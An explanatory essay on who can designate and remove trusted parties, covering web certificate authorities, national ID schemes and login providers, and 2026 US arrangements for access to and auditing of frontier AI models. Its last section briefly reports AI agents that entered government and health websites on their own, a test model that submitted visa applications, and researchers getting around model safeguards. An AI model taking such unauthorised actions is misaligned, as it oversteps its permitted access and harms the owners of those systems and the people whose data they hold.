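In 2011 Mozilla had to estimate from old scan data how many sites would break without Comodo. Public certificate logs have largely solved that problem by letting anyone look up which sites use an authority. They also let a site's owner spot a certificate that somebody else obtained in the site's name. Google engineers designed the logs after the DigiNotar breach, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack proof of logging.

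The logs also helped contain the damage from eMudhra's weak keys. They contained no certificates issued from the eight intermediates, so nobody could have used a forged one against Chrome or Firefox, which both require certificates to be logged. Many other programs don't check the logs. The removal also doesn't reach older devices whose makers no longer update them. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant, told Reuters that millions of these devices might trust the keys "for years, or forever".

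Automatic renewal has reduced the work of switching even more. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that opened in 2015, issues free certificates through software that proves control of a website and installs the certificate automatically. Other authorities accept the protocol this software uses, so a site that uses it can often change authority by editing a few settings. Switching still takes a lot of manual work for a bank with hundreds of old machines and certificates that vouch for its legal identity.

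Shorter certificate lives force more sites to automate. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum adopted Apple's proposal to cut the maximum from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. After a cut-off date, old certificates can therefore last no longer than this:

| Cut-off date | Longest wait for the last old certificate to expire |
|---|---|
| November 2024 (Entrust) | 398 days |
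| November 2026 (eMudhra) | 200 days |
| After the March 2029 change takes full effect | 47 days |

Sites that renew their certificates every few weeks can leave a bad authority with little extra effort. But the renewals are ongoing work, even if the authority never misbehaves. A 47-day limit means about eight renewals a year, and an organisation that does them by hand is likely to miss one eventually and take its own site offline.

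Automation has also made Let's Encrypt very large. If browsers had to drop it, hundreds of millions of sites would need another authority within weeks. Switching would take little effort for each site, but it isn't obvious that the other authorities could take them all.

### Was Marlinspike right?

Marlinspike wrote in *SSL And The Future Of Authenticity* that the lock-in to certificate authorities was "as true for browser vendors as it is for individuals". Within five months, browser vendors dropped DigiNotar, which showed he was wrong about them. He had also thought it unrealistic to delete VeriSign from a root store, but in 2018 Chrome finished withdrawing trust from the certificate business that VeriSign had sold to Symantec.

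Browser makers got this ability partly by building tools that did not exist when he wrote, such as the logs and the cut-off dates. Chrome's growth also helped. By 2017 so many people used Chrome that most sites had to switch certificate authorities to keep visitors from seeing a warning. Google therefore had much less to fear from acting first than Mozilla had in 2011.

Individual users gained much less. Someone with a Mac can mark an authority as "Never Trust", and Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Chrome will apply that setting. But that person still loses every site the authority certifies, as in 2011, because a user can't give millions of site owners five months' notice.

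If users can choose whom to trust, a government can pressure them to trust it, a danger that Marlinspike didn't discuss. In 2019 internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government root certificate, which let the state read their encrypted traffic. Users who installed it had nominally chosen to trust it, but Google, Mozilla and Apple overrode that choice by blocking the certificate.

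### Who can remove the browser makers?

Browser makers can now force changes across the whole industry without accusing anyone of misconduct. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*, reported that on 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting authorities' keys that use one widespread signature method, to prepare for quantum computers. Affected site owners have a little over three months to get new certificates. DigiCert told its customers that Chrome will also limit each authority to two active roots from September 2027. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets out its own schedule for dropping roots with old keys.

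A user who dislikes these decisions can install another browser in a few minutes, but hardly anyone chooses a browser for its root store, and on an iPhone even Chrome has to use Apple's. Site owners have to get a certificate that every major browser accepts, so the strictest browser effectively sets the rules for everyone.

A certificate authority that Chrome removes has no independent body to appeal to. Google runs a competing authority, Google Trust Services, which can gain customers from the ones Chrome removes. A government could take Chrome away from Google. The US Justice Department tried to force a sale in a case about search, but a judge refused to order it in September 2025.

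So far there is little sign that Google has abused its power. It publishes its reasons, anyone can read the incident reports, and Apple and Mozilla made the same decision about Entrust. But Google could start to behave badly, as any trusted party could, and it would be much harder to replace than Entrust.

### Article 45

The European Union has tried to limit the browser makers' power. Since 2014 EU law has provided for "qualified" website certificates, which confirm the legal identity of a site's owner and are issued by authorities that a national supervisor has approved. Browser makers still accepted only those authorities that also met their own conditions. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise qualified certificates, in Article 45 of a revised regulation on digital identity.

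Hundreds of security researchers objected to the draft EU regulation in an open letter in November 2023. Under the draft, each member state could approve an authority that every browser in the EU would have to accept, for any website in any country. A browser maker could not remove an authority without the agreement of the government that approved it, even if that government misused the authority to intercept traffic or the authority was as badly run as DigiNotar. The draft also stopped browser makers from adding their own security requirements.

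The Commission replied that the certificates were meant to show people who was behind a website, and that nothing in the text let governments intercept traffic. National supervisors already audited the authorities. Supporters also asked why a few companies, mostly American, should decide which European authorities to trust. The question is reasonable because those companies are so hard to remove.

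The final regulation, which took effect in May 2024, kept the duty to recognise qualified certificates and display the owner's identity, as well as the ban on further mandatory requirements. But lawmakers added two protections. A recital, or explanatory note, says that browser makers remain free to secure web traffic as they think best. And Article 45a lets them take precautions against "an identified certificate or set of certificates" if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. They must then notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

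DigiNotar would clearly have met the conditions for the exception in Article 45a. Entrust might not have, because Google's complaint was about years of poor compliance, not a breach affecting particular certificates. The exception therefore suits emergencies better than a slow loss of trust, and the state that approved the authority still makes the final decision.

The law's effect depends largely on whether "recognise" means using a qualified certificate to secure the connection or only displaying the name in it. When the law was adopted, the Commission said it meant only displaying the name, and that browsers could keep their own rules for authenticating encryption keys. European standards now allow a site to use two certificates, an ordinary one that the browser judges by its own rules and a qualified one that only confirms who owns the site. If browsers can insist on this arrangement,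 they keep the power that the researchers feared they would lose. But a recital and a Commission statement protect that power less strongly than an article of the law would, and the EU's courts could interpret the law differently.

In August 2025, over a year after the regulation took effect, Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Netlock, even though Netlock was a qualified provider under Hungarian supervision. This fits the Commission's narrow reading of the regulation, but it is weak evidence because the Commission had missed its May 2025 deadline for the technical standards, and browsers did not yet have a settled way to recognise qualified providers' certificates.

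## National identity numbers and login providers

An American whose Social Security number leaks usually has to keep it, whereas a website whose certificate authority loses browsers' trust can get a certificate from another authority and keep its address.

The two cases differ because identity systems have separate parts, and some are much harder to replace than others. An identifier, such as a Social Security number, distinguishes one person's records from another's. A provider checks that a user is who they claim to be and vouches for them to a bank or government office. Both depend on a technical system of cards, chips, databases and software. A country can change its identity card manufacturer without changing anyone's number, and it can change its login provider without replacing the cards.

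### "Not for identification"

The US government created the Social Security number in 1936 to record each worker's earnings, which it needed to calculate benefits. Other uses appeared quickly, according to *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history from the Social Security Administration. State unemployment offices began identifying workers by the number almost at once, and some employers preferred applicants who already had one. Within months the agency was giving a number to anyone who applied.

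In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the Social Security number whenever they set up a new system of permanent accounts for individuals. Most began using it only when computers arrived, including the civil service in 1961 and the IRS in 1962. Congress made banks collect it from all customers in 1970, and later laws extended it to school lunches, student loans, blood donors and divorce decrees.

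The Social Security Administration tried to discourage the use of its numbers as identification. From 1946 its cards carried the words "For Social Security Purposes Not For Identification", according to the agency's *Version History*. In 1961 it changed the first part to "For Social Security and Tax Purposes", and in 1972 it dropped the warning. A federal report concluded in 1973 that the number was unsuitable as a national identifier, but Congress kept passing laws that required its use.

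The number became a general identifier through many separate decisions. Each office chose it because nearly everyone already had one, and each adoption gave the next office more reason to do the same. Private companies followed, since federal law generally let them ask for it.

The US Social Security number works reasonably well as a label, but it is insecure when a bank or phone company treats knowing it as proof of identity, as if a username were also a password. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer put a sample card bearing the real number of an executive's secretary into wallets sold at Woolworth's. By 1943, 5,755 people were using her number. The Social Security agency cancelled it and gave her a new one, but twelve people were still using the old number in 1977.

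### Why nobody has replaced the number

*Securing Americans' Identities* (House Committee on Ways and Means, 2019) records a subcommittee hearing on the future of the Social Security number, held after the Equifax breach. Steve Grobman of the security company McAfee testified that criminals could buy stolen numbers for as little as $1 each. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had worked on programmes to improve identification since 1992 and said that none had succeeded.

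Jeremy Grant, who coordinated an industry group on identity, said every proposal he had seen for a new identifier would cost billions of dollars and confuse hundreds of millions of people, "with very little security benefit". His members would have had to change their systems, so he had a stake in the question. But if banks treated a new number as a secret too, thieves would start collecting it.

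In 1997 the Social Security Administration estimated that giving almost 300 million people a more secure card, with the same number on it, would cost between $5.1 billion and $10.5 billion. It has used more than 50 card designs since 1936, and all of them remain valid because replacing the old ones would cost too much.

Replacing a single person's number is also difficult. The agency's acting commissioner, Nancy Berryhill, said at the hearing that a new number was often a last resort because it came without a credit history, which makes it harder to borrow for a house or car. The subcommittee's chairman described a mother in Arizona whose local office had told her to change her daughter's entire name before the girl could have a new number. The agency had no such rule, and the girl eventually got a new number.

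Paul Rosenzweig of the R Street Institute, another think tank, proposed publishing everyone's number in a phone book. After a transition period, no company could reasonably accept the number as proof of anything, though it would still work as a label. This would cost far less than issuing new numbers. However, customers of any company that was slow to change would be exposed to fraud, and Congress has not tried it.

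Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, partly removed the Social Security number as an identifier. In 2015 Congress ordered it to take the numbers off its cards. CMS (2019), the agency that runs Medicare, reported that it had mailed more than 61 million cards with new, random identifiers in nine months, three months ahead of the deadline. In the second week of January 2019, 58% of claims in traditional Medicare used the new identifier. Medicare kept accepting the old number on most claims until the end of that year, so patients did not lose care when a doctor's office was slow to update its files.

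Medicare could replace its identifiers because it issued the cards, paid the claims and kept the list that matched old identifiers to new ones. Nobody has that kind of control over how banks, employers and credit bureaus use the Social Security number.

Mass replacement of Social Security numbers came up again in 2025, when Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had unlawfully copied the number database to a cloud server. He said security staff had discussed possibly having to reissue millions of numbers (Michigan Public, 2025). In March 2026 the agency's inspector general was reviewing a separate complaint that a former official had misused its data (OPB, *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data*, 2026). These are allegations, and no mass reissue has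 followed.

Congress has instead helped victims through a law, signed in October 2026, that gives people whose numbers have been misused a single contact at the Social Security Administration (SSA), according to FedScoop's *SSA to tighten up service to identity theft victims under new law* (2026). The government is also improving the database. The SSA's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) announced corrections to nearly 15% of active numbers, including 17 million missing dates of death. Better records should reduce fraud, but they also give other agencies more reason to rely on the number.

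### Aadhaar after the 2018 judgment

India's Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that a government body, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), links to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. More than a billion people have one. A bank or welfare office can ask UIDAI whether a number and a fingerprint match, so it doesn't have to accept the number alone as proof of identity. UIDAI both issues and checks the numbers, so people have no other provider to turn to.

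In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare payments and income tax but ended its compulsory use for bank accounts and mobile phones. It also struck down the part of Section 57 of the Aadhaar Act that let private companies use the system. Only government bodies and organisations covered by a specific law could still check identities through Aadhaar, according to the law firm KSandK's *Government Amends Norms to Restore Aadhaar Verification Process for Private Entities*.

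The government began to loosen the restriction in March 2019, less than six months after the judgment, with an ordinance that let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar if the customer agreed. Parliament passed it into law that July. In January 2025 the government let other private organisations apply for approval to use the system. Digital India's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) shows that the ministry did this by changing rules made under the Aadhaar Act, which is easier than passing a new law, although ThePrint's *Govt amends norms to restore Aadhaar verification process for private entities* (2025) described it as a change to the act itself.

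A legal analysis on Mondaq said it was unclear what the criteria for approving these organisations were and how the new rules would fit with the court's concerns about misuse. It also said Aadhaar could make checking customers much cheaper. Private use is more restricted than it was before 2018, but companies still have a strong commercial reason to want it.

Government use has grown too. Burt (2026) reported in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* that from 1 October people would need an Aadhaar biometric check to get subsidised cooking gas refills. Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026) reported that Aadhaar handled about 100 million checks a day and that UIDAI was preparing for 250 to 300 million. Macdonald (2026) reported in *UIDAI plans Aadhaar reforms for Indians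 abroad as it broadens domestic use* that UIDAI also plans to extend Aadhaar to Indians abroad. Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026) reported that by November UIDAI had signed up 300 organisations to verify people offline.

This growth can exclude people whose fingerprints don't scan well or whose records don't match. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a randomised rollout of fingerprint checks for food rations in the state of Jharkhand. The checks alone did not reduce theft from the programme, but they cut rations by about 10% for people who had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card.

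Some Indian rules now let people claim benefits without passing an Aadhaar check. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that a social justice ministry notice of 14 October let people use other documents if they had no Aadhaar or their biometrics failed. If local offices apply the notice, it will help the people who need it most, though it doesn't reduce anyone else's dependence on Aadhaar.

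The Supreme Court used its legal power to cut off private companies. But UIDAI kept the database and the ability to answer queries, so the government could readmit companies without building anything.

### ID.me and the US tax agency

The IRS dropped Equifax's identity checks in 2017 and in June 2021 hired ID.me, a company that compares a selfie with the photograph on a driving licence or passport. According to GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025), the IRS had to move fast because Congress had ordered a website for a new child tax credit, and ID.me was then the only company certified to the required standard. The IRS commissioner said in 2022 that about 70% of people got through ID.me's checks, compared with about 40% under the agency's previous system.

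In January 2022 taxpayers learned that everyone with an online IRS account would soon need ID.me. That month the company's chief executive, after first denying it, admitted that ID.me compared new selfies with a large collection of other faces to catch repeat fraudsters. Members of Congress from both parties objected, and on 7 February the IRS promised to move away from face recognition.

Two weeks later the IRS said taxpayers could have a live video interview instead of a face scan, but the interviewer would work for ID.me. TheBlaze quoted the IRS calling this a "short-term solution" while it prepared to use Login.gov, the government's own login service. Don't Mess With Taxes' *House Oversight Committee members also investigating ID.me contracts, verification methods* (2022) also reported that the agency planned to join Login.gov eventually.

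For more than two years the IRS had a good reason not to switch to Login.gov, which did not meet the required standard. In March 2023 an inspector general found that the agency running Login.gov had misled its government customers about this. That December the IRS called ID.me the only qualified option for a trial of free online tax filing, according to Biometric Update's *US tax office chooses ID.me over Login.gov for digital ID pilot*. The Treasury had told the IRS to consider Login.gov, but TIGTA (2024), the inspector general for tax administration, reported that planning for it had raised concerns among stakeholders.

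Login.gov gained its certification in October 2024, and the IRS said it was making plans to potentially use the service. In December 2025, however, the IRS's *IRM Procedural Update* (2025) removed Login.gov as a way for tax professionals to register for the agency's online services. In January 2026, Biometric Update (2026) reported a five-year, $1 billion Treasury contract with ID.me. The IRS had committed $234.7 million to ID.me licences and support between June 2021 and April 2025.

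Login.gov's *Program Roadmap* (2025) listed more than 100 million accounts and 54 agencies and states as customers, so lack of scale doesn't explain why the IRS chose ID.me over Login.gov. But the IRS may have been right, because GAO had found technical problems with Login.gov that its managers were slow to fix.

The US Government Accountability Office found that the IRS could not show any measurable goals for its identity checks and relied on its provider, ID.me, to assess its own performance. One of ID.me's main measures, the "true pass rate", left out people who gave up partway through. An agency that doesn't know how many people its current provider turns away can't judge whether another would turn away fewer.

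The protests of 2022 improved how ID.me handled taxpayers' data, but taxpayers still had to use the company if they wanted an online account. The IRS now requires ID.me to delete face scans within 24 to 48 hours, and officials have inspected the code that does so.

### How Britain closed Verify

Britain launched GOV.UK Verify in full in May 2016. People logging in to a government service chose a certified company, such as Barclays, Experian or the Post Office, to check their identity and vouch for them. This choice of provider was close to the trust agility that Marlinspike had wanted for the web.

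Too few people could use Verify successfully. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2019 that the service had 3.6 million users, against a target of 25 million by 2020. The government had forecast that 90% of people who tried to sign up would succeed, but only 48% did. Nineteen government services used Verify, fewer than half the number planned.

In October 2018 the government announced that it would stop funding Verify and expected the private sector to take over. Instead, three of the five remaining companies left by the spring of 2020, and their users had to sign up with another provider or find another way to access services. The pandemic then brought a rush of benefit claims, and the government extended the scheme. Verify closed in April 2023, four and a half years after the announcement.

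The closure of GOV.UK Verify caused little disruption because services had never depended on it alone. The tax office had kept its older login, Government Gateway, which many more people used, and benefit claimants could prove their identity by phone or in person. The government had also started building a successor, GOV.UK One Login. Verify accounts did not transfer to it, so users had to prove their identity again, but most had to do so only when they next used a service.

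When the certified companies lost their position, users could no longer choose between providers. The government runs One Login and intends it to become the single login for its central services. In May 2025 One Login lost its certification under the government's identity standards after a supplier let its certificate lapse. One Login kept running, and departments continued to move services to it.

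### Estonia's flawed cards

Estonians use a state identity card with a chip to log in to banks and government services, sign contracts and vote. The chip holds a private key, as a website's server does. In August 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic told Estonia that a fault in software from the chipmaker Infineon made these keys guessable. They estimated that breaking one key would still cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing time.

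The fault affected about 750,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. The government announced it on 5 September but left the cards working while engineers prepared a fix, even during local elections in October. The chips could also use a kind of key that did not have the fault, so cardholders could install new keys from home without getting new cards.

On 3 November, once the risk of attack had grown, the government blocked the online functions of every card that still had the old keys. The update service was overloaded, and for the first few days the government gave priority to doctors, officials and others who needed their cards for work. Everyone else had to wait or use phone-based alternatives. Blocked cards still worked as physical identification and for travel. People had until the end of March 2018 to update, and most of those who regularly used their cards online did so.

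Estonia also replaced Gemalto, the company that had supplied the faulty cards. A rival now called Idemia began supplying new ones in late 2018. The government had chosen Idemia before it learned of the flaw, so the change was not a punishment. The government later sought €152 million from Gemalto over a separate breach of security rules and settled for €2.2 million.

Estonia could change card suppliers because it owned the identity scheme and bought only the cards. Nobody's identity number changed, and banks and government offices did not have to accept a new login method. The new supplier, Idemia, only had to make cards that worked with the systems people already used.

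### BankID and the missing contract

Swedish banks launched BankID in 2003 so that customers could prove their identity online. It now has more than 8.5 million users in a country of about 10.6 million. They use it to file taxes, book doctors' appointments, sign rental agreements and send money by phone. No law requires people to have it. Government agencies began to accept it because so many people already had it through their bank, and once agencies and shops accepted it, people needed it.

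The banks that own BankID decide who can have it. A user needs a Swedish identity number and an account with a participating bank. This excludes some recent immigrants, people banks have turned down, and some people with disabilities who can't use the app. A private competitor, Freja, works with many government services but fewer businesses.

In October 2023 an official inquiry proposed that the state issue its own electronic identity, with stricter identity checks and no need for a bank account. The EU's revised digital identity regulation, which contains Article 45, also requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Both would help people who can't get BankID, but they would do little to weaken BankID's position unless banks and shops also accepted the new identity. The banks have little commercial reason to accept it.

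The Swedish government also has no general BankID contract that it could end. It could stop public agencies from accepting BankID, but people would still need it for payments and private services.

### What made some of them removable

| | People affected | Time taken | Who was shut out or had to start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security numbers on Medicare cards | 61 million | Nearly four years from the law to the last card | Almost nobody, because both numbers worked for a time |
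| Private use of Aadhaar | Over a billion holders | Immediate, with a partial reversal in under six months | Companies, which had to check customers in other ways |
| ID.me at the IRS | Over 150 million uses of IRS services, 2021 to 2024 | No removal almost five years after the promise | People who fail ID.me's checks |
| GOV.UK Verify | 3.6 million users in early 2019 | Four and a half years | All users, who had to prove their identity again |
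| Estonia's card keys | About 750,000 cards | Two months to the block, seven to the final deadline | Cardholders who had not updated |
| BankID | Over 8.5 million users | No removal | People without a participating bank |

How hard an identity system is to replace depends more on how many organisations have to act than on how many people use it. Medicare changed identifiers for 61 million people, while ministers needed years to close a login scheme with a small fraction of that number. A login provider mostly checks that people are who they claim to be, so an office can change providers and keep its files. An identifier is part of the files themselves, so replacing the Social Security number would require thousands of banks, employers and agencies to match old numbers to new ones, and any that made a mistake could lose track of somebody's pension or debts.

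A working alternative also has to exist before the removal starts. British taxpayers had Government Gateway, and Estonia's chips could already use a second kind of key. The IRS had no certified alternative when it promised to leave ID.me, and it had used ID.me for more than three years by the time it got one.

Keeping an alternative costs money and can look wasteful while the main system works. The British government originally hoped that Verify would replace departments' separate logins. If Verify had reached 25 million users and the tax office had closed Government Gateway, shutting it down would have locked millions of people out of their tax accounts.

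## Who is designated as trusted with powerful AI

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Because such a model can help attackers as well as people who repair software, Anthropic gave access only to organisations it had chosen. By the end of the year the US government was also influencing who received the strongest models and how their makers checked them.

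People call three different parties "trusted" in these arrangements. A developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, holds the model. An approved user may use a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public can't. An evaluator judges whether the model and its developer are safe. In the United States in early December 2026, the terms of each designation looked like this:

| | Developers | Approved users | Evaluators |
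|---|---|---|---|
| Designator | Nobody formally, though the government reviews their new models | The developer, with the government commenting on its list | The developer hires outside auditors; the government runs its own testing institute |
| Criteria | In a federal framework, unpublished as of mid-October | The developer's own; none published by the government | None in the companies' list of commitments |
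| Term | None published | None published by the government | No deadline for auditors to finish |
| Appeal | None published | None published for the government's decisions | None published |
| Power to withdraw | The Commerce Department, which has used export controls | The developer, or the government by pressing it | The developer, by changing auditors |

### Lists that the companies drew up

Anthropic named its access programme Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems and in the open-source code that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

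OpenAI opened a cybersecurity programme in February. Individuals could join by verifying their identity, companies could apply for whole teams, and OpenAI invited some researchers to use more permissive models. It later ran Daybreak, a programme for its cyber model. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* compares Daybreak to Glasswing.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology, where a model's advice could help somebody develop a vaccine or a weapon. According to its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI decides whom to approve by considering who the customer is, what the work is for, how good the customer's biosafety and security are, and how somebody might misuse the model. Approved laboratories get detailed answers to questions the ordinary version won't answer, but OpenAI still blocks help with making weapons.

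Developers can easily remove a user from these programmes, because the model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and the customer receives only the answers. If Anthropic closes one partner's account, the harm falls mainly on that partner, whereas Mozilla couldn't drop Comodo without breaking thousands of websites. Taking a model away from its developer is much more disruptive, because every customer loses it at once.

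### The government joins the decision

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directed agencies to set up a voluntary system in which companies would give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before a wider release (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

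Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. In *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, Mills (2026) reported that the department acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. The controls concerned foreign access, but Anthropic took both models offline altogether. It disputed the controls and could restore access only after weeks of negotiation.

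On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request. OpenAI sent officials the customers' names and received feedback. By OpenAI's measure, the strongest version had not reached the level of hacking ability it calls critical. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, that version found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked. The government had therefore asked for tighter limits than OpenAI's safety rules clearly required.

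OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step and said such a process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began.

CNBC then reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's explicit approval for their partner lists. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws that AI finds, and one source said the program would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. A White House official replied that companies take part voluntarily and that the government doesn't approve model releases.

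The report about Gold Eagle relies on anonymous sources, but OpenAI itself had said that it gave officials its customers' names. No law required this, though OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this action made the system "voluntary" in name only. The centre is a liberal think tank that often criticises the administration, but Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, has also described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

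The arrangement seems to have continued after GPT-5.6. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

### Why restrict access at all?

The safety case depends largely on timing. When a model finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix and customers have to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody hasn't fixed yet.

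Suppose a new model can find 600 serious flaws in common software, and software companies can repair ten a day. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can still use 300 of the flaws a month later. If only the companies have it for the first 60 days, they can repair all 600 before attackers get it.

A developer that restricts a model too much can admit more users the following week, but nobody can undo the harm if it admits too many and attackers use the model to shut down a hospital or steal its records. This is a strong reason to start with a short list of users, even if officials aren't sure how dangerous the model is.

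There is also a case for involving the government. A company that delays a release loses customers to competitors that don't, so each company has a reason to persuade itself that its model is safe. A government can make all of them wait. It also has secret intelligence about who is planning attacks, which can justify rejecting a customer that looks respectable to OpenAI. If a model is already helping attackers, officials may need to act before a court can hear the case.

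The head start lasts only until another developer releases a comparable model. In the example, if a rival model became freely available after 20 days, attackers would have 400 flaws to choose from. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. One benchmark is weak evidence of a model's skill at hacking, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, saw the launch as a reason not to slow American companies down, writing that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules".

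Access lists also do not prevent accidents inside the companies. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got into websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC. OpenAI did not notice the intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory. Even a perfect list of customers would not have prevented them, because the model caused the trouble without a malicious user.

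### The accountability objection

Critics of the government's role mostly accept that some models are dangerous. They object that officials can decide which companies may sell or use a valuable technology, and that those officials need not publish criteria, give reasons or hear appeals. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted user before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested.

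Both examples are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that the administration used its influence in this way. But when the Commerce Department imposed the export controls, the government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's attempt to exclude the company as a supplier. The controls may have been justified, as the centre concedes. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's models were more dangerous than others or whether officials were retaliating against the company.

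The safety case supports letting officials act quickly and keep some intelligence secret, but it gives much less support to hiding the whole procedure. Officials could say which model abilities trigger a review, how long a restriction may last and who hears an appeal, without revealing why they distrust a particular customer. They might reasonably keep the exact tests secret so that developers can't train a model to pass them.

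The Center for American Progress itself wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether anyone can check the government's reasons for stopping a model, rather than whether it should ever stop one.

### A review framework that outsiders can't read

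The administration finished its framework for reviewing new models on 1 August and showed it to a selected group of technology companies. The administration generally left out smaller companies and those that release open-source models, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the document, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while the rest work without knowing what the framework says.

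Stigler's theory that established firms gain most from rules about who may enter a market would predict that the framework favors large developers. A large developer that has read the framework can design its tests and schedule its release to fit it, while a newcomer may not know whether its next model is covered. The Center for American Progress describes the covered models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced, so the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better model.

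The problem is worse for developers of open models, which anyone can download. OpenAI agreed to a staged release of GPT-5.6, which it could offer to a few customers first and to more later. A developer that publishes its model can't do this, because it can't limit who uses the model or take it back.

The evidence that the system favours incumbents is still incomplete. The heaviest known restrictions fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, and many small companies will never train a model powerful enough for the rules to cover. The framework might even exempt them explicitly. As of 13 October it was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed which models it covers among the unanswered questions. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

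### Auditors who report to the company's board

On 29 September, AI industry executives had lunch at the White House and signed a commitment they called "morally binding". Trump signed it too. The six companies that joined are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive was at the lunch, but Microsoft did not join.

The companies promised internal controls, a team to prevent their models from breaking into other people's systems, and an external auditor who would report to an independent committee. According to Görgen, who is highly critical of the agreement, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg explained that this committee would be each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the auditor's reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for breaking the agreement but did not say what they would be.

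The administration then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

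On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

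The agreement remains voluntary, and no date obliges the auditors to finish their work.

Even so, outside auditors could do a lot of good, as Transluce's discovery of the OpenAI intrusions suggests. But a company that chooses its auditor, pays it and alone receives its findings can replace one that is too strict without anyone else knowing why. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but the law requires the audit, the auditors publish their opinion, and regulators can bar bad auditors. Two weeks before the lunch, the advocacy group ARI and other organisations asked the Senate to require independent audits of AI models (ARI, 2026). ARI had also helped lead the campaign to publish the framework.

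OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI division have also been discussing a private standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to launch by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. These companies would help designate their own evaluators and write the rules those evaluators apply. They know the technology better than almost anyone, but OpenAI's record on reporting is poor. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had got into an Australian health portal, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox.

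### Government testers and licensed verifiers

The US government's evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's is the AI Security Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed in 2024 to let the US evaluator test new models before release. Those agreements were voluntary and gave the evaluator no power to stop a release.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to get CAISI's approval would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test every new frontier model. If CAISI had too few staff, it would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined.

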